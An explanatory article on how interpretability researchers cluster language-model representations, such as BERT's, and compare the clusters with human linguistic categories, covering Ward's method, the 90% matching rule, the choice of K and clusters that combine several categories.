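# Clusters in neural representations that match no human category

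## How clusters are found in a language model and compared with human categories

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. It represents text internally as long lists of numbers. To learn what those numbers represent, researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks produce their output, can have an algorithm group similar lists without giving it any human categories. They then look at which words ended up together. Some groups are familiar, such as superlative adjectives, places in Germany, and percentages. Many match none of the researchers' own categories. These groups may mix several of those categories, share an obvious feature that nobody had thought to include, or have no shared feature that anyone can find.

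This three-way division comes from *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022). BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a small language model by today's standards. Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models, but the 2022 study still shows most clearly how the groups arise.

### Tokens, layers and representations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then processes them in a series of layers, each of which computes a new vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token, using the token's previous vector and information from the surrounding tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer. The version of BERT in the 2022 study has 12 layers, and each representation consists of 768 numbers. Because the surrounding words affect the representation,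 "bank" in a sentence about rivers has a different representation from "bank" in a sentence about loans, and the two can be in different clusters.

A representation is also a point in a space, here one with 768 dimensions, and the distance between two points measures how much two representations differ. Words that people use in similar ways tend to lie close together. Linguists proposed the idea behind this in the 1950s as the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show that just counting nearby words, and treating each word's counts as a vector, separates fruits from computing words. In Wikipedia, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times, near "strawberry" 60 times and near "digital" 5 times, while "computer" appears near "digital" 1,670 times and almost never near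 either fruit.

Training a modern language model has a similar effect, although the model does not store such counts. If two contexts have the same likely continuations, the model can use similar representations for both. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of a sentence about an organism that grows roots and another about an organism that has green leaves. In the paper's small demonstration, words and contexts about animals clustered in one region and those about plants in another, although the model was given no labels for either class. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes the distribution of probable next tokens as a bridge that aligns the representations of different contexts. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides rather than by predicting the next word, but much the same reasoning applies.

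"Used in similar ways" covers more than meaning. Two words may share a grammatical role, a capital letter, a suffix or a position in the sentence, and any of these can bring their representations closer together. Distance alone does not show which one did so, so a group of neighbouring points needs interpretation.

### From news sentences to a thousand clusters

A cluster is a group of representations that an algorithm puts together because they lie close to one another. To obtain clusters from BERT, Dalvi and colleagues randomly drew 250,000 sentences, about 5 million tokens, from a collection of 2018 news text. They reduced these to about 210,000 tokens by removing words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and closed-class words, a small, fixed set that includes "the" and "of". The clusters therefore cover the less common content words of news English and exclude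 the words that make up most of any text.

The cut was needed to save memory. The clustering algorithm uses the distances between all pairs of points, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of points, and 200,000 vectors already take about 400 gigabytes. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022), a companion study from largely the same group, made nearly the opposite selection, dropping the rare words and keeping up to ten occurrences of each of 25,000 more frequent ones. The broad patterns held when the group repeated the analysis on a sample of rarer words.

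Next, the researchers ran the sentences through BERT and recorded the representation of every selected word at every layer. When BERT split a word into several pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors, so each occurrence of a word contributed one point per layer. They then clustered the points from each layer separately.

The algorithm is agglomerative hierarchical clustering. Every point starts as a cluster of its own, and at each step the algorithm merges two clusters into one. Ward's criterion, which dates from 1963, determines which two. Großwendt, Röglin and Schmidt (2019), in *Analysis of Ward's Method*, state it as follows. For a cluster A, let Δ(A) be the sum of the squared distances from its members to their mean, a measure of how spread out the cluster is. The cost of merging A and B is the spread that the merger adds:

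D(A, B) = Δ(A ∪ B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

At every step the algorithm merges the pair with the lowest cost. The same cost has a second form, which Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, use and which is easier to work by hand:

D(A, B) = (|A| × |B|) / (|A| + |B|) × (distance between the two means)²

Here |A| is the number of points in A. Suppose that representations had two dimensions instead of 768, and that five words lay at these invented positions: "walked" at (0, 1), "jumped" at (0, 3), "walking" at (4, 0), "jumping" at (4, 4) and "bread" at (10, 2). For two single points the first factor is ½, so merging "walked" with "jumped" costs ½ × 4 = 2. No other pair is as cheap, and the algorithm joins them. The full sequence runs like this:

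| Step | Merger | Cost | Clusters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "walked" + "jumped" | ½ × 4 = 2 | 4 |
| 2 | "walking" + "jumping" | ½ × 16 = 8 | 3 |
| 3 | the two past forms + the two "-ing" forms | 1 × 16 = 16 | 2 |
| 4 | the four verbs + "bread" | ⅘ × 64 = 51.2 | 1 |

Steps 2 and 3 both merge clusters that are a distance of 4 apart, but step 3 increases the within-cluster sum of squares twice as much because it joins two pairs rather than two single points. Ward's criterion penalises merging large clusters, so it tends to produce compact groups of moderate size.

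The example also shows that whether a cluster matches a human category can depend on when the merging stops. With three clusters left, the past-tense verbs and the "-ing" forms each have their own cluster. With two left, the points have not moved, but both forms are in a single cluster, and a grammarian who distinguishes the two forms has no single name for it.

Dalvi and colleagues used K = 1,000 clusters per layer, an average of about 210 word occurrences in each. They wanted to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words. Two standard procedures for choosing K did not give them a reliable value. Sajjad and colleagues had the same problem: one procedure led to ever smaller clusters, and the other gave ten clusters for the whole vocabulary. They tried values from 200 to 1,600, chose 1,000 as a compromise, and found largely the same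 trends across layers with 600. K = 1,000 is therefore a workable setting, but there is no evidence in the data that it is the true number of groups.

The mergers form a tree, which contains a clustering for every possible K. The tree also shows which clusters are siblings, meaning they would merge with each other next. In BERT's tree, a cluster of decimal numbers from percentages was the sibling of a cluster of decimal numbers from sums of money.

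Ward's method is greedy. At each step it makes the merger that adds least to the total spread within clusters, and it never undoes a merger, even one that leads to a poor grouping later. Großwendt and colleagues proved that the total spread is at most twice the minimum when the best clusters are far enough apart. Otherwise, it can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is doubtful that BERT's representations are separated well enough. When Dalvi and colleagues tried to assign new words to the cluster with the nearest mean, the assignments were inaccurate, which they attributed to the clusters' irregular shapes. An odd cluster may therefore result partly from the algorithm and not only from the model.

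### The human categories on the list

A human category is a class that people have fixed in advance, such as "past-tense verb", and a tag set is a full list of such categories of one type. The two studies compared their clusters with these:

- **Penn Treebank parts of speech:** 36 grammatical word classes, with separate tags for, say, singular and plural nouns, plus 12 tags for punctuation and currency symbols.
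- **Semantic tags from the Parallel Meaning Bank:** 73 classes of meaning, such as colour, role or geopolitical entity.
- **Chunking tags:** 11 types of phrase, which become 22 tags because each one also marks whether a word begins the phrase or continues it.
- **CCG supertags:** 1,272 tags from combinatory categorial grammar, each of which describes the phrases that a word combines with and the phrase that results.
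- **WordNet:** a lexical database that sorts word senses into broad classes, including 26 for nouns, such as food, plant or person.
- **LIWC:** word lists that psychologists drew up to study personality and health through word use, with headings such as work, space and emotion.
- **Surface and position categories:** shared letter sequences, prefixes, suffixes, capitalisation, and first or last place in the sentence.

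The researchers labelled the 210,000 words automatically. For parts of speech, semantic tags, chunks and supertags, they trained classifiers on human-annotated text and used them to tag the news sentences. Sajjad and colleagues report accuracies between 94.9% and 96.9% for the classifiers in their study. For WordNet and LIWC, the researchers looked up each word in the lexicon, so a word has the same category in every sentence.

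A cluster is aligned if at least 90% of its members fall in one category on the list, and unaligned otherwise.

### What makes a cluster a concept

Dalvi and colleagues needed a definition to judge whether a cluster is meaningful, which is a separate question from whether it matches a list. They "loosely define" a concept as "a group of words that are meaningful", by which they mean that the words share some linguistic relation. The relation may be one of meaning (the names of ice-hockey teams), grammar (verbs in the first person singular), position in the sentence, or spelling (words that begin with "anti"). A cluster counts as a concept only when a person recognises the relation. Three annotators, who could see the surrounding sentences, recognised one in most of a sample of 279 clusters from BERT's last layer.

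A cluster counts as uninterpretable if a person cannot identify any relation among its words. Dalvi and colleagues add that BERT may plausibly have learned relations between words that people cannot comprehend. They do not test this idea, so it is not a finding. When three annotators find no pattern, the result depends on both the annotators and the cluster, and it cannot establish that no pattern exists. Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptX*, a short description of the annotation software, present the assumption behind the whole procedure, that the representations form meaningful groups, as a hypothesis. They also allow for groups that reflect only a pattern in the task or the data.

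### Three kinds of unaligned cluster

Dalvi and colleagues sorted the clusters that matched no category into three kinds, and gave four examples.

Two of the examples are compositional clusters, which can be described by a combination of listed categories but not by any single one. One consists of verbs in different forms. The Penn Treebank gives each verb form its own tag, so no tag covers enough of the cluster, although a single "verb" category would. The other consists of singular and plural nouns, many of them words for food and plants. Describing it takes two part-of-speech tags and two WordNet classes, although a single "noun" category would cover it.

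The next example is a cluster of compound words. It is an unlisted cluster, meaning that people can see what its members share, but no category or combination of categories in the tag sets describes it.

The last is an uninterpretable cluster. The researchers looked at its words and found no common property.

The study gives four examples of the three kinds of cluster but no counts, so it doesn't show how common each kind is. Whether a cluster is compositional or unlisted depends on which categories are on the list. If the list included a category for compound words, a cluster of compounds might count as aligned. The annotators in effect added that category, since "compound" is one of the labels they made up as they worked. A longer list would help less with the uninterpretable cluster, because the people who examined it had no candidate category to add.

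### Later models, and a second way of dividing up representations

Everything so far concerns one small model from 2018. Later researchers have kept the general approach but changed the clustering algorithm, mostly because Ward's method does not scale. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) still uses Ward's method, with K = 400, but only as a baseline for a newer method. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) ran hierarchical clustering on representations from the model Qwen2.5-3B. The clustering needed 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 tokens and failed beyond that. Their replacement assigns each representation to the nearest of a fixed number of learned vectors, and handled 500,000 tokens in about 2.5 gigabytes.

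Unaligned clusters also appear in models of programming code. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) studied three such models, including DeepSeekCoder-V2-Lite. They used k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They found clusters that blend control flow, error handling and identifier use without fitting any single tag, and 21 clusters whose role remained unclear.

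*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) studied models as large as Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per representation. Its algorithm finds dense regions of points, gives each token a degree of membership in a cluster, and leaves points outside the dense regions unassigned as noise. In the median case, only about 45% of tokens fell into any cluster. Ward's method assigns every point to a cluster, so a puzzling cluster in BERT may contain words that a density-based algorithm would have left out.

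Much of the recent evidence about unnamed structure comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn directions rather than clusters. An SAE is a second network trained to approximate each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In symbols, a representation h is approximately b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector, the d's are the learned directions and the a's are their strengths, or activations, nearly all of them zero for any given token. One learned direction together with its activation is called a latent. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, explain that models pack more concepts into a layer than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, and SAEs are an attempt to separate these concepts. A latent can be weakly or strongly active on a token, whereas membership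 in a Ward cluster is all-or-nothing. Several latents can also be active on the same token, although it belongs to only one cluster per layer. For example, "Walking" at the start of a sentence might activate one latent for "-ing" forms, another for movement and a third for sentence openings. Yu and colleagues turned latents into groups by assigning each token to its most active latent, which makes latents comparable with clusters but discards every other latent active on that token.

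## Why a coherent cluster can fail the matching test

Dalvi and colleagues report that three annotators examined 279 of the clusters from BERT's last layer and found 243 (87%) meaningful. They also report that only 30% of clusters in that layer matched a part-of-speech tag, and that no other kind of category on the list did better. These results are compatible because the annotators could accept any relation among the words, whereas a cluster passes the matching test only if a single listed category covers nearly all of it. A coherent cluster can therefore fail the test, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the model.

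### The 90% rule and a misprinted formula

A cluster C passes the test if some human category H satisfies

|C ∩ H| / |C| ≥ 0.9

where |C| is the number of members in the cluster and |C ∩ H| is the number of those members that belong to the category.

Sajjad and colleagues print a different formula, which also counts the words that the cluster and the human category share but divides by the size of the category. For a cluster that contains 50 of the 2,000 adjectives in a dataset, the printed formula gives 50/2,000, or 2.5%, so the cluster fails. Dividing by the cluster's own size gives 50/50, or 100%, so it passes.

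The printed formula is almost certainly a mistake. Under it, a cluster would have to hold 90% of all the adjectives in the data to count as an adjective cluster, and a single cluster containing every word would match every category. Two clusters could not each hold 90% of a category's occurrences, so the 48 Penn Treebank tags could match at most 48 clusters per layer, but the paper reports that 13% of BERT's 1,000 clusters per layer, or about 130, match one. Its text also describes the match as a share of the words in the cluster. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023) later wrote the formula with cluster size as the divisor in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*.

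Even the correct version of the test measures only how much of a cluster falls within a human category, not how much of the category falls within the cluster. The cluster of 50 adjectives passes although 1,950 other adjectives lie elsewhere, so a match does not mean that the model groups all adjectives together. Hawasly and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of human categories that at least one cluster matches.

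Whether a cluster passes also depends on what counts as a member. Dalvi and colleagues count every occurrence of a word, while the formula in the companion study counts distinct words. Suppose a cluster contains four adjectives ten times each and one noun twice. It passes if every occurrence counts, because 40 of its 42 members are adjectives (95%), but fails if each distinct word counts once, because only four of five are adjectives (80%).

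### How many clusters pass

For the 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer, Dalvi and colleagues found these matches:

| Type of category | Clusters matched |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| CCG supertags | 87 |
| Chunking tags | 63 |
| WordNet | 39 |
| First word in the sentence | 35 |
| Shared letter sequences | 20 |
| LIWC | 15 |
| Suffixes | 5 |

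The rows do not add up to a total because a cluster can match several types. A cluster of surnames, for example, can match both "proper noun" and "capitalised". When the researchers merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, the share of clusters that matched a part of speech rose from 30% to 50%. About 200 clusters had therefore failed the part-of-speech test only because the Penn Treebank divides nouns, verbs and other classes so finely.

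Sajjad and colleagues tested seven 12-layer models and averaged the results over the layers. The overall columns below give the share of clusters that matched a category of any type. The researchers merged the part-of-speech tags into 27 groups and the semantic tags into 15 for the coarse columns.

| Model | Parts of speech, fine | Parts of speech, coarse | Overall, fine | Overall, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
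| XLNet | 17% | 39% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| BERT, cased | 13% | 42% | 47.2% | 61.5% |
| RoBERTa | 18% | 43% | 50.1% | 62.9% |
| BERT, uncased | 16% | 43% | 50.4% | 63.6% |
| ALBERT | 17% | 42% | 51.6% | 64.0% |
| Multilingual BERT | 26% | 53% | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| XLM-R | 24% | 47% | 72.4% | 81.0% |

The paper's text gives the largest overall gain from coarse tags as 17 points, for uncased BERT, the version that ignores capital letters. In the paper's table, however, uncased BERT gains 13.2 points, and the largest gain is 14.3 points, for cased BERT. The 13% for parts of speech in cased BERT is well below the 30% in the earlier study of the same model, partly because the average includes the lower layers, where few clusters match parts of speech. The two studies also sampled different words.

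XLM-R ranks highest partly because of how it splits words. Its vocabulary has to cover the many languages it was trained on, so it cuts words into more and smaller pieces than a single-language model does. Many of its clusters, especially in the lower layers, consist of words that share such a piece, and these clusters match the categories for suffixes and letter sequences. Suffix matches ranged from 1% of clusters in cased BERT to 25% in XLM-R, and letter-sequence matches reached 48%. Some pieces have a grammatical function, such as "ful", which turns a noun into an adjective, but a cluster of words that share a piece with no such function, such as "ome", also passes the test.

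Word fragments fill many clusters even in an English model. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted RoBERTa's 50,265 vocabulary entries into 200 clusters, using the fixed vector each entry has before the model takes context into account. Of these clusters, 59 contained only word fragments and special symbols.

Fragments cannot fully explain XLM-R's lead, because XLM-R also had more part-of-speech matches than cased BERT. Sajjad and colleagues speculate that a harder training task, such as learning many languages, makes a model learn more about linguistic distinctions. But the order can change with further training. After Hawasly and colleagues fine-tuned both models to tag parts of speech, 68.3% of BERT's last-layer clusters matched a tag, against 56.3% of XLM-R's.

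A higher percentage does not indicate a better model either. XLNet outperforms BERT on GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, yet has the lowest overall alignment of the seven models. In Llama-2-7B, a much larger model not trained to tag words, only 27.5% of clusters at layer 20 matched a part of speech under a stricter 95% rule. That figure fell to 22.2% when the researchers left out the rarest and most frequent words, so it depends on the sample of words as well as the model.

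### Thresholds, tags and taggers

A BERT cluster has about 210 members on average, so a typical one passes with 21 exceptions and fails with 22, though someone reading the words would be unlikely to notice the difference. Sharma and colleagues varied the threshold for 350 clusters from CodeBERT, a model of programming code, and found that 332 matched a syntactic tag at 85%, 328 at 90%, and 314 at 95%. Raising the threshold from 85% to 95% reduces the number of aligned clusters by only about 5% but doubles the number of unaligned ones, from 18 to 36. The choice of threshold therefore matters more for studying the unaligned clusters than for reporting the overall percentage.

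The fineness of the tags has a larger effect, as the coarse columns show. Sajjad and colleagues take the rise in matches under coarse tags as a sign that models learn a coarser hierarchy than the tag sets contain. That may be right, but some rise is guaranteed because merging tags can never turn a match into a failure. A cluster that is 90% past-tense verbs is also at least 90% verbs, and a single tag called "word" would match every cluster. To test whether models favour these particular coarse classes, one would have to compare them with classes of similar size made by merging the fine tags at random. The paper reports no such baseline. Coarse tags also help only with clusters whose members all fall within one broader class. Other clusters need a combination of categories from different tag sets.

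Some clusters have no suitable category on the list. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators labeled one cluster "ice hockey", which is not in any of the tag sets. Such a cluster can still pass the test if nearly all its members are singular nouns, for example, but the matching tag then doesn't describe what sets the cluster apart. Similarly, the two clusters of decimal numbers, one from percentages and one from sums of money, both match the tag for cardinal numbers, which does not distinguish them.

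Errors in the automatic tags count toward the 10% of mismatches that the test allows. The part-of-speech tagger in the study by Sajjad and colleagues tagged 96.7% of test words correctly. If its errors fall at random, a cluster of 210 past-tense verbs will contain about seven wrong tags, well below the limit of 21. But a cluster in which 92% of members are past-tense verbs would fail, because about 3.3% of those verbs would have the wrong tag, leaving roughly 89%. Errors are probably more common among rare and ambiguous words, so a cluster of such words could contain many more wrong tags. Tagging errors could also produce false matches, because the taggers are themselves versions of BERT and may confuse the same words that BERT's representations place close together.

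A coherent cluster can also fail to match WordNet or LIWC because their categories ignore context and so lack some distinctions that the model makes. If "Apple" has the category "food" in every sentence, it counts as an exception in a cluster of technology companies, even though the model has correctly separated the company from the fruit. This helps explain why matches with both lexicons are most common in the embedding layer, where a word's vector does not yet depend on its context, and decline in the higher layers. Matches with parts of speech, which the taggers assign in context, mostly become more common in the higher layers.

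### Why two standard procedures gave no usable K

The number of clusters, K, also affects whether a cluster passes the matching test. If K is too small, clusters that would match different categories merge and fail the test, while too large a K makes many clusters so small that they match almost anything. In the BERT study, neither of the two standard procedures for choosing K, the elbow method and the silhouette method, gave a usable value, because one value was too small and the other too large.

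For the elbow method, a researcher plots the total spread within clusters against K and looks for a bend, after which further splits reduce the spread only slightly. The spread always falls as K grows, reaching zero when every point is its own cluster, so the researcher can't choose K by finding the lowest spread. In the five-word example from the previous section, the spread is 77.2 with one cluster, 26 with two, 10 with three and 2 with four. The fall from 77.2 to 26 is by far the largest, which puts the bend at two. Sajjad and colleagues found no such bend in their data, so the method kept leading to smaller clusters, many with fewer than five words. This may be because language has groups inside groups, such as soccer players within athletes within people, and no level stands out.

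The silhouette method scores each point by comparing two average distances:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the point's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A point in a compact, isolated cluster scores close to 1, and a point on the border between two clusters scores close to 0. A point alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The researcher chooses the K with the highest average score.

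In the five-word example, three clusters separate the past-tense verbs, the "-ing" forms and "bread". For "walked", a is 2 and b is about 4.56, so s is 0.56. For "walking", a is 4 and b is about 4.56, so s is only 0.12. The average over all five words is 0.27. Putting the four verbs in one cluster and "bread" in another raises the average to 0.38. The method therefore selects the clustering that mixes the two verb forms, because "bread" is far from the verbs and the two forms are close together. Something similar may explain the method's ten clusters for the real data. They may be well separated, but they are far too broad to match a category such as "past-tense verb".

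### Small clusters match by chance

Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster with just two words, "good" and "great". All its members are adjectives, so it passes. They call the high scores that result from many such clusters wrong, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that half of the words in the data are nouns and a fifth are adjectives, and that someone draws groups of words at random. If a category has a share p of the words, the chance that all n words in a group belong to it is pⁿ:

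| Words in the group | All adjectives | All nouns | At least 90% nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 20 | about 1 in 100 trillion | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 5,000 |

A quarter of random pairs would count as noun clusters. Only about one in 5,000 random groups of 20 would, even though the 90% rule allows two exceptions in a group that size. Chance matches are more likely than the table shows when there are many tag sets, because a pair that fails as a noun cluster may still match on capitalisation, a suffix or a semantic tag.

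Real clusters are not random draws. "Good" and "great" are close together because people use them in similar ways. But this pair would pass the matching test whether or not the model treats adjectives as a class, so the match is very weak evidence that it does. Raising K creates more such pairs and increases the alignment percentage without any change in the model, so percentages from studies with different values of K are not directly comparable.

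Researchers can exclude very small clusters or check whether their matches are due to chance. Hawasly and colleagues count only clusters with more than five different words, which removes the worst cases. Grindrod and Grindrod set aside many clusters of ten or fewer entries because these were devoted to specific words or word parts. To check for chance, researchers could count how often a random group of the same size matches any category on the list, and trust the cluster's match only if this is rare.

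### How later studies choose K and compare algorithms

Most later work still sets K by experience. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, used 600 clusters for two tasks and 400 for two others. Sharma and colleagues tried the elbow method on code models, again saw no clear bend, and settled on 350. In their 2026 study of learned vectors, Yu and colleagues tested their choice of 400 by removing each input's assigned concept from the representation that determines the prediction and measuring how much the model's confidence changed. On one dataset and model, the average change was 0.720 with 200 concepts, 0.729 with 400 and 0.712 with 800. These differences are small, so the test supports 400 as a reasonable setting but doesn't show that it is the right number.

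Other recent projects choose K by how well people or models can interpret the resulting clusters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) groups nearly 14 million short text tags rather than internal representations, but the same trade-off applies.

Small values of K, the number of clusters, grouped unrelated ideas together, while large values split related ideas apart. Coherence stopped improving between 40,000 and 80,000 clusters. The developers chose 80,000, discarded about 17,000 that were not coherent enough, and merged near-duplicates, leaving just over 33,000 concepts. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) groups SAE latents, trying values of K from 10 to 300 in steps of 10 and scoring each on one clustering criterion and two interpretability criteria. It uses a language model's judgments only to choose the level of detail, not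 as independent proof that the groups are real. This caution is sensible because clusters selected for being easy to interpret will look interpretable afterwards.

Some clustering methods do not need a fixed K. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses dynamic tree cutting, which can cut different branches of the merger tree at different heights. This method still needs settings, in this case a minimum cluster size of three and a preference for many small clusters, and it leaves some items unassigned. Density-based algorithms do not need K either, but the number of clusters they produce depends on other settings, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) illustrates.

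The choice of algorithm can matter as much as K. Hawasly and colleagues applied Ward's method and k-means to the same representations from the last layer of fine-tuned BERT, with K = 600 and a 95% threshold. For parts of speech, 47.8% of Ward clusters matched a tag, compared with 60.2% of k-means clusters. The figures were 46.8% and 58.8% for semantic tags, and 67.2% and 70.5% for CCG supertags. K-means could also process the full dataset of 906,000 words, which raised its part-of-speech figure to 68.3%, about 20 points above the Ward figure for the same model.

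Results can differ even with the same algorithm. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on parts of speech and used Ward's method with K = 600, and they report that 87% of last-layer clusters match one tag. Their threshold was 90% instead of 95%, they sampled words differently, and they do not mention a minimum number of different words per cluster. In the CodeBERT clusters, raising the threshold from 90% to 95% lowered the share of matching clusters by only four percentage points, so the threshold alone probably does not explain the 39-point gap, and the cause is unclear.

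K-means does less well when the criterion is relevance to the model's predictions. Yu and colleagues had three language models rank the concepts from k-means, Ward's method and their own learned vectors by how well the concepts explained a prediction. The learned vectors had the best average rank in eight of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, Ward's method in three and k-means in one. An algorithm that produces more matches with a tag set therefore does not necessarily produce the groups that best explain the model's predictions.

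### What a failed match implies about the model

An unaligned cluster is evidence about which differences are large in a model's representations. It indicates that, at the chosen K, the words the algorithm grouped together do not closely follow any one distinction on the list. Training can change which differences are large. When Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT to label the syntactic role of each token, the number of unaligned clusters fell from 22 to 9. When they fine-tuned it to recognise programming languages, the number rose to 55, and many of these clusters turned out to group patterns that recur across languages. The number rose because the second task depends less on keeping syntactic categories apart, not because the model had become worse at that task.

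A model can represent a category even if a cluster fails to match it. In the five-word example with two clusters, the cluster of four verbs matches neither past-tense verbs nor "-ing" forms. But the first coordinate is 0 for "walked" and "jumped" and 4 for "walking" and "jumping", so it separates the two forms perfectly. The representations therefore encode verb form, which the clustering hides because other differences are larger.

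Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, found a comparable situation in Llama-3-8B, using an SAE with 131,072 latents. They took about 250,000 tokens of English with hand-checked parts of speech and trained a simple classifier for each of 17 classes to recognise that class from the active latents. The classifiers did well for most classes, and best for closed classes and punctuation, but no class corresponded to a single latent. The researchers then ranked the latents by their weight in each classifier and counted how many they needed for 95% of the tokens in the class to have at least one of them active. Each class needed a compact group of latents. The size of the group varied, and related classes shared some latents.

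To check that the classifiers had not memorised words, the researchers also retrained them with a random part of speech assigned to each word, and found that memorisation did not account for the original results. Someone who looked for one latent per part of speech would have found no match and might have concluded that the model does not represent parts of speech, even though groups of latents carried that information. A classifier cannot show whether the model uses that information.

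## Clusters that combine several categories, such as verb forms or singular and plural nouns

Sajjad and colleagues give three examples of compositional clusters. One contains past-tense, present-tense and gerund ("-ing") forms of verbs. Another contains verbs about thinking. The third contains place names and the related adjectives, such as "Sweden" and "Swedish". The categories combine differently in each cluster, which affects what a researcher can conclude from the description.

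### Unions, intersections and shared topics

A cluster is a union of categories if each member belongs to at least one of them. The cluster of verb forms is a union because every word in it is a past form, a present form or a gerund. A cluster is an intersection if each member belongs to all the categories, for example if every word is a verb about thinking.

A cluster whose words belong to two categories at once still passes the matching test if either category is on the list. If 90% of the members are both verbs and words about thinking, then at least 90% are verbs, and the cluster matches "verb". Dalvi and colleagues' annotators gave two labels to some clusters of this kind, such as hyphenated adjectives and superlatives that end in "-est". A part-of-speech tag can match either of these clusters, but it covers only one of the two labels.

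The cluster of thinking verbs must therefore have failed for another reason. Sajjad and colleagues describe it as different forms of verbs with a specific meaning, so its structure is closer to "(past OR present OR gerund) AND thinking". Its verbs fall under several tags, and their shared meaning limits them to a small part of all verbs. The verbs in the cluster of past, present and gerund forms also resemble one another in meaning, and the researchers say that none of their categories adequately captures this resemblance. A union of tags explains why that cluster failed the test, but not why BERT grouped those particular verbs.

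The cluster of places and adjectives is also formally a union of geopolitical entities and adjectives, but this description is too broad because it also covers "red" and "slow". The cluster's members share a topic. A union of two tags from the semantic tag set fits the cluster much better. One tag covers geopolitical entities such as "Japan", and the other covers geopolitical origin, such as "Parisian" and "French". But neither tag links "Swedish" to "Sweden" rather than to "France", so a cluster about a single country would need a topic category that the tag set lacks.

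Clusters that combine categories also appear in fine-tuned models. In 2024 work on explaining predictions, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of film reviews. A cluster at layer 0 simply combined two tags, comparative and superlative adjectives, and included both positive and negative words. A cluster at layer 6 contained adjectives and adverbs with negative sentiment, so its words were grouped partly by meaning.

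Specht and colleagues found a related trend in two larger and newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They had a language model label each cluster as syntactic, semantic, mixed or unclear. The share of mixed clusters grew in the later layers, while the share of purely syntactic ones fell after about the first half of Llama's layers and the first two thirds of Qwen's. Over all layers, 45.1% of Llama's clusters were syntactic and 45.7% semantic, against 53.2% and 39.8% for Qwen, so at most 9.2% and 7.0% were mixed. These figures depend on how the labelling model applied the label "mixed". The label also covers only combinations of grammar with meaning, so a cluster of three verb forms with no common meaning would count as syntactic.

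### How many tags a cluster needs

A researcher can test whether a union of tags describes a cluster by applying the 90% rule to the tags' combined share. Suppose a cluster has 100 tokens, of which 55 are past-tense verbs, 30 are gerunds and 15 are third-person present forms such as "walks". The most common tag covers 55% and the two most common cover 85%, so the cluster fails with either one or two tags. It passes with all three, which cover 100%. Because each token has only one part-of-speech tag, the best union of a given size consists of the most common tags in the cluster, and there is no need to search through combinations of tags.

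Sajjad and colleagues did this for all seven of their models, using the Penn Treebank tags. Each numbered column below gives the percentage of clusters that needed that many tags, and the "up to" columns add these percentages together.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | Up to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 13 | 11 | 14 | 38 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 47 |
| XLNet | 17 | 12 | 9 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 42 |
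| BERT, uncased | 16 | 12 | 13 | 41 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 48 |
| RoBERTa | 18 | 13 | 11 | 42 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| ALBERT | 17 | 13 | 15 | 45 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 52 |
| Multilingual BERT | 26 | 20 | 14 | 60 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 65 |
| XLM-R | 24 | 23 | 18 | 65 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 70 |

A combination of three categories can explain a majority of all clusters only in the two multilingual models, although the paper's text states the claim without this restriction. The share is lower still among clusters that need a combination. In cased BERT, 87% of clusters match no single part of speech, and two or three tags describe 29% of these (25% of all clusters). In XLM-R, 76% match no single part of speech, and two or three tags describe 54% of these (41% of all clusters).

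The paper explains its counting rule in one sentence, which allows 90% of a cluster's words to come from N categories. This leaves unclear whether the rule counts words or occurrences, and whether each tag must contribute a minimum share. The table suggests that the explanation omits a condition. Under the simplest reading, the 53% of cased BERT's clusters outside the table would need seven or more tags. But as the number of tags rises from three to six, the percentage of clusters falls from 14 to 6, 2 and 1, so a jump to 53% after that would be strange. If the researchers excluded some clusters, their "majority" may refer to the clusters in the table, since 38 of the 47 percentage points for cased BERT come from clusters with three tags or fewer.

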